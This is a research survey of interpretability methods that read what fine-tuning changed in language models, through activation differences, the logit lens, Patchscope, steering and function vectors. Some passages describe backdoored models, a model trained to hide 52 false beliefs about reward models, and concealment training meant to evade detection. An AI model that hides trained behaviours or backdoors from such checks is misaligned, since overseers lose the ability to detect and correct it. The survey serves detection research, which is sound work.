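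Minder and colleagues apply the model's final normalisation to the difference before the unembedding matrix, as in the ordinary logit lens. RMSNorm rescales every vector to the same size, so in the toy model the differences (0.3, 0, 0) and (0.003, 0, 0) both give "gold" a probability of 82.8%. A high probability is therefore no evidence that fine-tuning changed much at that layer.

### Patchscope and steering

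The researchers read each difference in two further ways. One, Patchscope, uses the model's remaining layers to decode the difference. The researchers gave the fine-tuned model a short prompt of repeated words, "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. At the question mark, they replaced the middle-layer vector with the activation difference, then recorded which words the model predicted next. The repetition makes the model more likely to name what the inserted vector represents.

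To tune this method, the researchers first rescaled the difference to the typical length of a vector at that layer, then tried 30 multiples of it, from 0.5 to 200. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, was given the resulting word lists without a description of the training topic and picked the multiple whose words fitted together best. Because the example words themselves tended to appear in the results, the researchers also repeated the procedure with two other sets of examples and kept only tokens that ranked reasonably high with all three.

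To steer the fine-tuned model, they added a multiple of the difference to every position while it answered 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They used the largest multiple at which the answers stayed coherent. If the difference represents the training topic, the answers should shift towards that topic.

### Cats in a model trained on numbers

One of the 33 models is a Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned only on number sequences. The training gave it a preference for cats, which nobody could guess by reading the data. This effect, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data, is called subliminal learning.

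When Minder and colleagues applied Patchscope to this model's activation difference, "cat" ranked fifth, and "tiger" and "kitty" were also in the top ten. The top result, with a probability of 95.3%, was an arrow that apparently echoed the prompt's format, while "cat" had about 0.3%. Looking only at the top result would have missed the cat words, but three of them in the top ten are hard to explain by chance when the underlying texts are random web pages.

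Steering made the preference much more obvious. When asked for the joke about the barista, the steered model produced "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". An investigating agent with access to these results concluded that the model had learned content centred on cats and pets, and its conclusion received full marks.

### Four families of models

The 33 models come from seven original models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

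| Family | Training material | Original models | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | Invented documents supporting one of five false claims | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen3 32B | 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or dangerous advice on extreme sports | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 6 |
| Subliminal learning | Number sequences that induce a preference for cats | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 |
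| Word guessing | Games of Taboo with the secret word "smile", "leaf" or "gold" | Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 9B | 6 |

For each false claim, the group generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. One claim is that cakes should be baked at 450°F with butter straight from the freezer. Another is that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, though they rejected it. The others concern a drug for the nerve disease ALS, Roman concrete, and a programmers' comment that supposedly makes reviewers skip code. The word-guessing models are Cywiński and colleagues' Taboo models.

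Because 20 of the 33 models belong to the false-facts family, the overall percentages mostly reflect models each trained on many documents about one subject.

### How many of the words are relevant

To score the readings, the group gave GPT-5 mini a description of the training material and a list of its most frequent words, then asked which of the top 20 words at each of the five positions were relevant to the material. GPT-5 mini graded each set of 20 three times, in different orders, and a word counted only if it was marked relevant every time. A model's score is the share of relevant words at its best position.

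With Patchscope, this share ranged from 20% to 80%, or 4 to 16 words out of 20. The logit lens showed the same trends, but the effects were weaker, which is unsurprising because it skips half of the model's layers. Patchscope runs those layers, which can turn a middle-layer vector into something closer to an output word.

The researchers also applied Patchscope and the logit lens to the average activations of the original and fine-tuned models, without subtracting one from the other. This gave far fewer relevant words. In a statistical analysis of what predicted relevance on unrelated text, whether the averages were subtracted mattered most, more than the choice between Patchscope and the logit lens. An exception was a Gemma 3 1B in which the researchers had trained all the weights instead of a LoRA correction. Its trace was strong enough to read from the fine-tuned model's activations alone.

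The scores depend somewhat on the grader. GPT-5 mini marked more words as relevant than Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and agreement between the three was only moderate (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). All three still found many more relevant words in the differences than in the averages. The scores for the false claim about code comments were inflated because Patchscope produced programming words at the first token of Gemma 3 1B even from the original model's activations. The group therefore left that claim out of its main figure.

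### What an investigator can work out

To test whether someone could infer a model's training from the word lists, Minder and colleagues gave the lists to an agent, GPT-5, and asked it to describe what each model had learned. The agent received the top 20 words from Patchscope and the logit lens for all five positions, along with steered and unsteered answers to the 20 requests. It could also send a few prompts of its own to both the original and the fine-tuned model. For comparison, a second agent received only the unsteered answers but could send up to 50 prompts. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

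| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Readings and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the readings and five prompts identified the broad objective of all but three models. This required only a grade of 2, which an agent can earn by naming the rough topic. The grading instructions give the example of "business strategy" for a model trained on documents about productivity at Mercedes. For the cake model, an agent that described technical culinary instruction with an emphasis on scientific terminology received a 3, although it had found only the subject and not the false baking advice. The 30% figure better indicates how often the readings led to the details.

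The chat-only agent did well on the Taboo models because they readily reveal that they play a guessing game. It did much worse overall when the group replaced GPT-5 with the weaker GPT-5 Chat, reaching a grade of 2 for only 12% of models, while the agent with the readings reached it for 97%. Access to the readings evidently compensates for much of the weaker model's lack of investigative skill.

It is unclear how much of this success is due to the logit lens. The agent saw the lens's words together with the Patchscope words and the steered answers, and the steered answers alone can be very revealing. For example, a steered cake model writes documents about baking.

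An investigator may not have the exact model from which fine-tuning started. To test whether this matters, the group compared ten of the false-fact models with an earlier version from before any chat training. The difference then included everything chat training had changed as well as the false facts. The traces were weaker, but the agent did about as well as before. The final round of training on one subject was therefore still detectable, even though it was comparatively short and the training before it was much broader.

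### Removing the difference

A readable trace could be a by-product that the model never uses. Minder and colleagues tested this by running the original and fine-tuned models side by side and replacing one component of the fine-tuned model's middle-layer vector with the original's:

h̃ = P h(original) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

Here δ is the average difference at one position. The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. In the toy model, δ points along the first coordinate. If the fine-tuned model's vector on some text is (0.9, 1, 2) and the original's is (0.4, 1.2, 1.9), the result is (0.4, 1, 2), which is the fine-tuned model's vector with its first number replaced by the original's.

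The group made this replacement at every position of a text and measured the change in the model's prediction error. They used three of the false facts and three small models, Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. On the documents used for fine-tuning, the error rose in all three models, so the component helps to predict them. On ordinary text, the error fell in Qwen and Llama, so the component makes their predictions worse there.

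This pattern suggests overfitting, in which a model adapts to peculiarities of its training data and does worse on other data. Every document in the cake set is about cakes, so a model can reduce its error by always favouring cake-related predictions, regardless of the input. This does no harm during fine-tuning, when all the text is about cakes, but it makes predictions slightly worse on a random web page.

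In Gemma, the error on ordinary text rose slightly instead. The researchers think the fine-tuned Gemma had moved so far from the original that copying in almost any component from the original does some damage. In a control that supports this explanation, they repeated the test with 64 other directions, each the difference between the original model's activations at two random positions in chat data. These replacements had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama, but in Gemma they raised the error about as much as the replacement along δ did on ordinary text. On the fine-tuning documents, replacing the component along δ raised the error much more than the control replacements did, even in Gemma.

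The test gives good causal evidence about how well the model predicts documents about cakes, but it doesn't measure whether the model still recommends an oven at 450°F. A model might lose its constant bias towards baking and still give the false advice when someone asks about baking.

The group also tried to prevent the trace from forming by fine-tuning the three models again while deleting the five difference directions from the middle layer throughout training. This weakened the trace only modestly, and the agent's grades fell for only one of the three models. Other directions presumably came to serve much the same purpose during training, so the vectors that the method finds are not the only ones that can carry the topic.

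### Mixing in other text

If the lean towards cakes helps in training only because every document is about cakes, adding other documents should remove that advantage. The group kept the 40,000 documents for each false fact and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 samples, one for every ten documents, weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With two web samples per document, steered answers were hardly closer to the training documents than unsteered ones, although some relevant words always remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

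Mixing also made the models learn less. The researchers measured how firmly each model had adopted a false fact by averaging its scores on three tests: a choice between the true and the false version, open questions, and a task in which the model compares two contradictory accounts. The scores fell as the share of ordinary text grew. The drop was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, where just 4,000 added samples reduced the trace to the level of the controls but also lowered the scores noticeably. Training on fewer documents likewise reduced both the trace and the learning. In the other two models, mixing reduced learning much less, so failed training alone does not explain their weaker traces.

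The causal test gave a consistent result. Replacing the component along δ did about half as much harm on the fine-tuning documents in models trained with two ordinary samples per document as in models trained on the documents alone. The models trained with ordinary samples had trained for three times as many steps and had moved further from the original model, which should have made the replacement more harmful.

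For the bad-advice models, the group mixed in unrelated chat conversations instead of web text. The traces on unrelated text weakened but did not disappear, and the agent with the readings still did better than the best chat-only agent. The misalignment persisted, with only slight reductions for some kinds of advice, so a model can keep most of an unwanted behaviour while its trace fades.

Minder and colleagues recommend that anyone training a model organism mix in as much unrelated data as possible while preserving the intended behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) later found that how interpretable a model organism is depends strongly on how it was trained.

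### Little trace of ordinary chat training

Commercial models go through broad training on many kinds of requests. To see whether this leaves similar traces, the group compared versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B from before and after chat training. The differences were no more informative than the controls, with one doubtful exception. At a single position in Qwen, the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including ones meaning "under the circumstance" and "on the basis of".

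Relevance is easy to judge when a model has learned about cakes, but chat training has no comparable subject, and few individual words would count as evidence of it. This weakens the comparison, as does the use of a public chat dataset in place of the developers' training data, which was unavailable. The method finds nothing recognisable after chat training, but this does not rule out a constant shift.

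An intermediate case is more informative because the training does have a subject. The group examined three versions of Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that handles images and text, which other researchers had adapted to medical, food or satellite images. The training examples varied much more than the documents about a single false fact. The traces were almost absent, although steering still had a small effect. An agent given the readings but no prompts beat the chat-only agent given 50 prompts, but it lost that advantage when it could also send five text prompts. It often formed the right hypothesis after seeing the readings, then got sidetracked by describing imaginary pictures to the models and asking about them.

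Narrow model organisms therefore make detection look easier than it would be in a more broadly trained model. They also differ from a model whose unwanted behaviour appears only under special conditions. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with five different backdoors and applied the logit lens to the average activation difference at every layer. The method can find a backdoor only if the backdoor leaves a trace on ordinary text, and training can suppress that trace.

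Comparing the two models' weights doesn't depend on such a trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the directions that fine-tuning had strengthened most in the weights and decoded them with a refined version of the Jacobian lens. A word naming the backdoor appeared among the first ten words in 11 of 12 settings, half of which involved models trained to behave normally without the trigger. Weight comparisons also miss some things, and no method in the study worked against every attempt at concealment.

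The study also included a control that Minder and colleagues lacked. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in these harmless models. So a difference from the original model can reveal what the training data was about without showing whether the model learned anything bad from it.

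### Why the middle layer?

The main results all come from the layer at 50% depth. Minder and colleagues chose it because they expected the middle layers to have the richest representations, citing two earlier studies. An appendix compares this layer with those at 25%, 75% and 100% depth, using Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and three of the false facts.

The share of relevant words rose with depth and was highest at the last layer. Steering worked best in the middle and generally got worse at deeper layers. The researchers conclude that the middle layer suits their purposes because it gives the most effective steering and still yields useful words. They add that a somewhat deeper layer, such as the one at 75% depth, might do even better. The comparison covered only four depths and two small models, so it can't show exactly which depth is best.

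The last layer is the best of the four for reading the training topic as words. At that layer, Patchscope has no remaining layers to run, so it reduces to the logit lens. An activation difference there also corresponds closely to a difference between the two models' outputs, which an investigator can measure without looking inside either model. The middle-layer readings show that the topic is already present halfway through, but they give no reason to think it is concentrated there.

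*Diff Mining*, by Minder, Dumas and others, tested its comparison of final logits against the middle-layer method on models trained with different amounts of added text, from none to two samples per document. The final logits yielded more relevant words at every ratio. An agent given these words also earned higher grades.

Some of the improvement may come from how the method combines texts. The middle-layer method averages 10,000 vectors and decodes the result. *Diff Mining* instead finds the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position of each text, then counts how often each token appears among them. A token can score highly even if its probability stays far too low for the model ever to produce it. Because the two methods differ in both the layer they use and how they combine texts, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes.

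The final logits were also informative about a model with more varied hidden beliefs. Researchers had trained a Llama 3.3 70B model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to hide them. On ordinary text, *Diff Mining* found words related to at least a third of these beliefs, including "chocolate", for the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin", for a belief about code in that programming language. On Spanish or multilingual text, it also found colour words, which matched a belief that reward models favour Spanish answers that mention a colour. English text had not revealed this belief.

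## The same behaviour trained in seven different ways

The traces that fine-tuning leaves may depend on how a model learned a behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Andrzej Szablewski and four colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery*, released in July 2026 and extended that October. They taught small models the same behaviour in seven ways, adjusted the training until every version showed it about equally often, and compared how well they could read it with the logit lens and other methods. For one behaviour, the logit lens scores differed twentyfold between versions.

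The October version covers 61 trained models, 40 built on OLMo 2 1B and 21 on Gemma 3 1B, plus 96 models trained to imitate other models.

### Three harmless habits

One group of models was trained to treat eight false claims about baking cakes as true, for example that a cake needs a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract and should cool in the freezer. Another group favours Italian food. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), which re-tested 19 of the models, gives the example of such a model suggesting panzanella when asked for the healthiest way to prepare cucumbers. The last group mentions submarines in any answer about military matters.

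Six of the seven training methods fine-tune a finished model, which is how researchers usually make model organisms. The training material takes one of three forms:

- pairs of answers for DPO, in which only the preferred answer shows the behaviour
- demonstrations, which are transcripts of a model behaving in the desired way
- invented documents that convey the behaviour indirectly

Each form comes in two versions, one with nothing else added and one with an unrelated sample for every relevant one.

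The seventh method, integrated training, has no separate fine-tuning step. OLMo's developers published the 378,301 preference pairs from its original DPO stage, so the group could alter a small part of that data and run the stage again. For Italian food, the group had a language model rewrite the preferred answers in 1.2% of the pairs. For submarines, they added rewritten pairs from other datasets, which made up 1.8% of the total. For cakes, they generated new pairs that differed in a single false fact, about 2.4% of the total. The model picks up the habit while it learns the rest of what preference training teaches, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in a commercial model. With Gemma, the group imitated this by running OLMo's preference training on the finished model, with the behaviour mixed in.

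### Making the behaviour equally strong

The behaviour will probably be easier to detect inside a model that mentions submarines in 90% of its answers than inside one that mentions them in 40%. Without a control for this difference, a comparison of training methods would mostly show which method had trained the behaviour most strongly.

The group therefore measured how often each model showed its behaviour on 435 prompts that invite it, using another language model as the judge. They then tuned the learning rate and the length of training until the six other versions roughly matched the integrated one. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, no trained model in the main results showed its behaviour more than 1% of the time.

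The methods needed very different amounts of data to reach the same rate. The integrated submarine model was trained on 385,283 pairs, about 7,000 of which involved submarines. Fine-tuning the finished model with DPO took only 368 pairs. The group left out the submarine models trained on documents, because an investigator could guess their trained behaviour from ordinary answers without looking inside them.

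### The score

The logit lens score starts from the activation difference between the trained model and OLMo as it was before preference training, measured on 10,000 chat exchanges. The group applied the lens at 35 positions, the last 3 of the prompt and the first 32 of the reply, and had a language model mark which of the top 100 words at each position were relevant to the behaviour. The score for layer ℓ is

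score_ℓ = (1/35) Σ_j Σ_(v in R_j) p_(ℓ,j)(v)

where R_j is the set of relevant words at position j and p is the lens's probability for a word. If "submarine" has 20% at some position, "naval" has 5% and the other 98 words are irrelevant, that position contributes 25%. The group computed the score at three of OLMo's 16 layers, at 50%, 94% and 100% depth, and kept the best.

Some words will look relevant by chance. To estimate how many, the group applied each behaviour's judge to models trained on the other behaviours, for example by counting submarine words in the cake models. They treated scores below this noise floor as uninformative, including many of the logit lens scores.

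These are the results for OLMo, with the rate at which each model shows its behaviour next to its score:

| Training | Cakes: rate | Cakes: score | Italian food: rate | Italian food: score | Submarines: rate | Submarines: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30.6% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 29.7% | 0.03% | 12.9% | 1.9% | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 28.5% | 0.07% | 14.5% | 0.88% | 74.9% | 20.8% |
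| Demonstrations, mixed | 29.0% | 0.01% | 9.2% | 0.10% | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 30.6% | 0.04% | 11.3% | 0.09% | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 24.4% | 2.1% | 14.0% | 0.12% | – | – |
| Documents, unmixed | 23.4% | 2.4% | 11.5% | 0.04% | – | – |

No training method made the behaviour consistently easy or hard to read with the logit lens. Unmixed demonstrations gave by far the highest score for submarines but one of the lowest for Italian food. Integrated training gave the lowest score for submarines and the highest for Italian food. Training on documents stood out only for cakes.

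The models don't all show the trained behaviour equally often, but these gaps can't explain the largest differences in score, because in those cases the models that show it less often score higher. The cake models trained on documents show their behaviour least often and have the highest scores, while the integrated submarine model shows its behaviour most often and has the lowest score. The match is loosest for Italian food, where the rates run from 9.2% to 14.5% and the judge agreed with known labels only 89% of the time.

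The effect of integrated training was clearer with other methods. With activation oracles and with steering, the integrated model was the hardest or second hardest to read for almost every behaviour, on both OLMo and Gemma. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 10.8% of attempts on integrated models, compared with an average of 41.1% across all trained models. Dilution is a plausible reason, since at least 97% of the examples in integrated training are unrelated to the behaviour.

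Chance seems to have little effect on the readings. They hardly changed when the group retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders, although most cake models were so hard to read that the readings had little room to vary. The source of the data mattered more. Submarine models trained on entirely generated conversations were harder to read than those trained on adapted real ones, though both showed the behaviour at about the same rate. Replacing OLMo with Gemma changed the ranking of the methods for cakes but largely preserved it for Italian food.

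### Middle layer or last layer?

The best layer depended on the behaviour. For the integrated Italian-food model, the score was 2.4% at the middle layer and 0.01% at the last. For the integrated submarine model, it was 0.005% at the middle layer and 3.4% at the last. For the submarine model trained on unmixed demonstrations, it rose from 0.04% at the middle layer to 68.7% at the last.

An investigator who read only the middle layer would therefore have found almost nothing in any submarine model. The 68.7% figure is also a weak example of reading a hidden layer, because it comes close to comparing the two models' outputs and because the lens would show it however small the change was.

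In its summary, *The Model Organism Lottery* describes the middle-layer scores for Italian food as no higher than the noise floor. This doesn't fit its numbers well. The integrated model scored 2.4% at that layer, and the main text treats that score as a real exception to the pattern.

Steering gives some causal evidence for the difference between the two behaviours. The group steered each model with its own activation difference and had an investigator guess the habit from the answers. Steering worked considerably better at the middle layer than at the later ones for Italian food, and better at the later layers for submarines. So in both cases, steering worked best at the same layers where the topic was clearest through the lens. The test doesn't show that removing the difference would stop the habit.

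The group repeated the scoring with the Jacobian lens, which makes no correction at the last layer and so gives the same readings there as the logit lens. The best-of-three Jacobian score is therefore at least as high as the logit lens score at the last layer, which was 68.7% for unmixed submarine demonstrations and 3.4% for integrated submarine training. The group published the other Jacobian scores only as a chart. Scores again differed widely between methods, with no stable ranking.

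### Reading without the original model

The signal almost vanished when the group applied the logit lens to the trained models alone. The highest score for any of the 19 OLMo models in the table was 0.08%. At the last layer, the submarine model that had scored 68.7% scored only 0.001%.

Without the original for comparison, the order of the methods also reversed. The integrated submarine model scored highest of the five, and the models trained on demonstrations scored lowest. Differences this small could easily be noise, but Wang and colleagues found the same order when they repeated the analysis with a different judge. Their scores were 0.09% for integrated training, 0.07% for both versions of DPO and 0.02% for both versions of demonstrations.

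The words behind these scores are less convincing. In the integrated model, 14 of the 20 relevant readings at the middle layer were "/sub" and "/nav". The judge took these for submarine and naval vocabulary, but they are also pieces of ordinary web page code. Without those readings, the models trained with preferences still have 6 to 8 relevant readings each, compared with 3 for the models trained on demonstrations. "Ships", "defenders" and "Buccane" appear in all five models, so the original OLMo might show them too.

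Wang and colleagues attribute the order to how much training damaged the models. Across the 19 models, the score without the original rose with general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and with the quality of ordinary conversation (0.61). DPO preserved both better than training on demonstrations or documents did. With so few models, it is hard to tell whether damage makes a model less readable or DPO happens to produce models that are both less damaged and more readable.

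Their second experiment is more informative because it compares pairs of models that follow the same rule. Other researchers had trained Gemma 2 2B to decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule, and Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with DPO. An agent then tried to infer each rule from ten decisions and the words the logit lens produced. The lens helped the agent more after retraining, but mainly in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. One model's rule depended largely on the brand. When it rejected a BMW, "BMW" entered the lens's top ten 64 times after retraining, compared with 13 before. The rule the agent inferred then predicted 76% of decisions correctly, up from 56%. Wang and colleagues chose this model as an illustration, so the size of its gain isn't typical.

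Sparse autoencoders did little better than the lens, even with the original model available. The group tested them on 12 of the Gemma models. Only one model rose above the noise floor on 50 unrelated prompts, but all five submarine models did on prompts about military topics. Prompts that make the model draw on what it has learned helped here, as they did with the Taboo models.

### Models that learned from other models

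The 96 additional models come from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. OLMo students learned from Gemma teachers, and Gemma students learned from OLMo teachers. The students trained only on questions and answers, and the group again matched how often they showed the behaviour.

Activation oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained teachers, well below the 41.1% for directly trained models. The teacher's own training made a large difference:

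| Teacher's training | Success on its students |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| DPO on a finished model | 6.0% |
| Integrated | 4.8% |

The group reports similar trends for steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. So a student of a DPO teacher is at least as hard to read as an integrated model, and it needs much less compute to train. Integrated training took about four hours on four high-end GPUs, while fine-tuning took about half an hour on one.

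The group suggests that ordinary model organisms are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style, which students don't inherit. Dilution may also contribute, because the group kept answers that lacked the behaviour, and most of the Italian-food teachers' answers lacked it.

A behaviour learned through imitation alone can still be easy to read. The group also used teachers that had no special training and followed an instruction in the prompt. Activation oracles read the students of these teachers particularly well. However, some of those students showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts or revealed it in ordinary answers, which confounds the comparison.

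### Does mixing in other text help?

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that mixing in one ordinary text for every ten training documents was enough to weaken the traces. The seven-method comparison used ten times that proportion and found no consistent effect. With activation oracles on OLMo, mixing made the behaviour substantially harder to read in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and changed little in four.

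The logit lens results are closer to the earlier finding. Mixing cut the scores of both kinds of submarine model, from 68.7% to 16.2% for one and from 20.8% to 9.5% for the other. The clearest exception is the Italian-food model trained with DPO, whose score rose from 0.88% to 1.9%.

That exception may have little to do with mixing. To match the behaviour, the group trained the mixed model with a learning rate ten times as high, in batches of 16 instead of 128, and on a twentieth as many Italian-food pairs. Across all eight comparisons, the mixed version was trained on between a twentieth and about 2.6 times as many relevant examples as the unmixed one, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the added text. The earlier study doesn't either, because it kept the number of documents fixed and let the behaviour weaken, so some of its fainter traces came from models that had learned less.

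The choice of measure also matters. Wang and colleagues applied a version of the earlier study's test to the seven-method models, using Patchscope on the middle-layer difference over the first five tokens of web text. Four unmixed models had a clear trace:

| Model | Relevant words, unmixed | Relevant words, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Italian food, DPO | 5.5% | 0% |
| Italian food, documents | 4.6% | 0.3% |
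| Submarines, demonstrations | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Cakes, documents | 22.5% | 25.2% |

On this measure, mixing removed nearly all of the trace in three of four cases, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from reading the models in different ways. For example, mixing doubled the logit lens score of the Italian-food model trained with DPO but eliminated its Patchscope trace.

The cake models trained on documents are harder to explain, because they most closely resemble the earlier study's models. Both studies taught false facts about cakes through invented documents, and both added ordinary web text from the same collection. The learning rate was the same with and without mixing, and the mixed model saw fewer cake documents (720 instead of 960), so extra training can't have restored the trace. The earlier study used 40,000 documents and different base models, and either difference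 could matter. Repeating its experiment on OLMo with the behaviour held constant would help settle the question.

Mixing in chat data also made the cake model worse at conversation. On a ten-point test, the original OLMo scored 5.3, the cake model trained on demonstrations alone 5.1, and its mixed counterpart 3.9. About 36% of the added conversation data was duplicates, which may explain part of the drop. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is a specific reason to, contrary to the earlier study's recommendation. They suggest instead training with DPO and then averaging the model's weights with the original's. If the original's share is small, this weakens side effects faster than it weakens the behaviour.

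### Small models and a single measure of behaviour

A model with about a billion parameters can learn to mention submarines, but it is probably too small for sophisticated deception. The group therefore calls for tests with larger models and more worrying behaviours. Some evidence suggests that the training method matters in larger models too. Among the 70-billion-parameter models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained, those that had learned from documents were more likely to confess than the others, even after concealment training.

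Models that show a behaviour equally often can still differ in other ways. For example, one might mention submarines only in a passing comparison while another discusses them at length. The group also trained each behaviour at only one strength. Submarines were the most frequent behaviour and generally the easiest to read. That may be because they came up so often, or because a fixation on one object is easier to convey in a list of words than baking instructions are. Training the same behaviour at several strengths would separate these explanations.

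Integrated training changes only the preference stage. The group expects a behaviour introduced earlier, such as during the initial training on web text, to be even harder to detect, but has not tested this.

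## Task vectors that steer a model but cannot be read

In the seven-method comparison, steering worked best at the layers where the lens showed the trained topic most clearly. *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a paper from April 2026, however, reports that some vectors can make a model carry out a task, such as naming capitals, even when the lens can't find the answer at any layer. If vectors like these also drive fine-tuned behaviours, someone who relies on the lens could miss them.

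### How to extract a task

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", it continues with "Lima". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the part of the activations that carries the task from the examples to the answer.

They gave GPT-J prompts whose example answers were scrambled, so the examples no longer revealed the task. Then they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The ten heads with the largest effect were mostly in the early-middle layers. A task's function vector is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs on intact prompts for that task.

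Adding this vector a third of the way through the model makes the model do the task on a prompt with no examples. Over six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The same vector yields "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it can contain at most the kind of answer wanted, not the answer itself.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* uses a simpler recipe:

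v_ℓ = average of h_ℓ over prompts with examples − average of h_ℓ over bare prompts

Both averages cover the same 15 inputs, and each of the longer prompts has five examples. The experimenters steered each model on bare prompts, trying many layers and many multiples of v_ℓ, and kept the best combination.

### Seventy-two pairs

The study covers 12 tasks, each phrased in eight ways, and six models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. A task counts as steerable in a model if the vector produces the right answer at least 10% of the time. It counts as decodable if the lens ranks the right answer among its top ten tokens at least 10% of the time at some layer.

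| | Lens finds the answer | Lens does not |
|---|---|---|
| Vector steers | 58 | 10 |
| Vector does not steer | 3 | 1 |

In most pairs, then, both methods succeed. These are the ten that steer but do not decode, along with how often the model gets the answer right on a bare prompt without the vector:

| Model | Task | Steered | Logit lens | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Capital of a country | 88% | 5.6% | 8% |
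| Llama base | First letter of a word | 46% | 0% | 17% |
| Llama base | Color of an object | 48% | 2.4% | 3% |
| Llama base | Category of a thing | 40% | 2.3% | 4% |
| Llama instruct | First letter of a word | 96% | 4.7% | 27% |
| Gemma instruct | First letter of a word | 100% | 8.1% | 41% |
| Gemma instruct | Color of an object | 90% | 5.9% | 6% |
| Mistral instruct | Capital of a country | 54% | 5.6% | 2% |
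| Mistral instruct | Color of an object | 88% | 7.1% | 2% |
| Mistral instruct | Synonym | 44% | 9.1% | 9% |

The paper counts 14 such pairs in its test with the tuned lens, compared with ten in its main count. By elimination, the extra four seem to be the sentiment-reversal task in four of the models. The main count leaves them out because it scores this task by whether the vector leans towards positive or negative words, and the lens succeeds by that measure.

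The three pairs that decode but do not steer are all in Mistral, and they are weak cases. For word reversal in the base model, the lens reaches 13.8%, just above the threshold, and steering reaches 8%, just below it. For sentiment in the same model, the lens scores 41.7% on a choice between two options, where guessing would get about 50%. The third pair is in the instruct model. The paper's text lists its task as sentiment, but the detailed results point to word reversal.

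### The capitals case

The clearest example is naming capitals in Llama's base model. Adding the vector at layer 4 of 32 gives the right capital 88% of the time with the best of the eight phrasings, and 66.5% of the time on average across all eight. The logit lens peaks at 5.6%, in the last layer.

The comparison is indirect because the lens figure comes from runs without the vector. In those runs Llama names the capital only 8% of the time, and at the last layer the lens shows the model's own next-token prediction, so it could hardly have found many capitals there. Most of the 82-point gap therefore measures what the vector changes, and the gap is little evidence of what the lens misses.

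*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports logit lens results for Gemma 2 2B on five kinds of question. At the best layer, the lens's top word was correct for 47% to 95% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but for at most 17% of those it got wrong.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* also applies the lens after adding the vector. In Mistral's instruct model, this raised the reading for object colors from about 1% to 92% and for synonyms by as much as 61 points. Both pairs are in the table above, but they become readable once the model is doing the task.

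In Llama's base model, the reading for capitals stayed at or below 7.8% even with the vector added. The paper concludes that function vectors in Llama and Gemma work through channels that the lens doesn't detect, perhaps by redirecting attention. But whatever happens in the middle layers, a model that is about to write "Paris" must have "Paris" at the top of its last-layer reading. The low figure more likely comes from the scoring. The steering test lets the model write up to five tokens, while the lens test looks for the first token of the answer at the next position. A reply that opens with a line break or "the city of" could therefore pass the steering test and fail the lens test.

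The first-letter task has the same mismatch without any steering. Llama's instruct model gives the right letter 27% of the time unaided, but the logit lens ranks that letter in the top ten at most 4.7% of the time, even though the readings include the last layer. So at least some of the gap between steering and reading comes from how the study counts answers.

### The tuned lens as a control

The gaps might arise because intermediate layers hold the answer in changed coordinates, as in the toy model with two swapped entries. The tuned lens serves as a control because, if the coordinates have changed, its correction should make the answers readable.

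The correction closed one of the 14 gaps, leaving 13 (93%). The gap that closed was for first letters in Llama's instruct model, where the reading rose from 4.7% to 12.8%, just crossing the threshold. For capitals in Llama's base model, the reading stayed at 5.6%.

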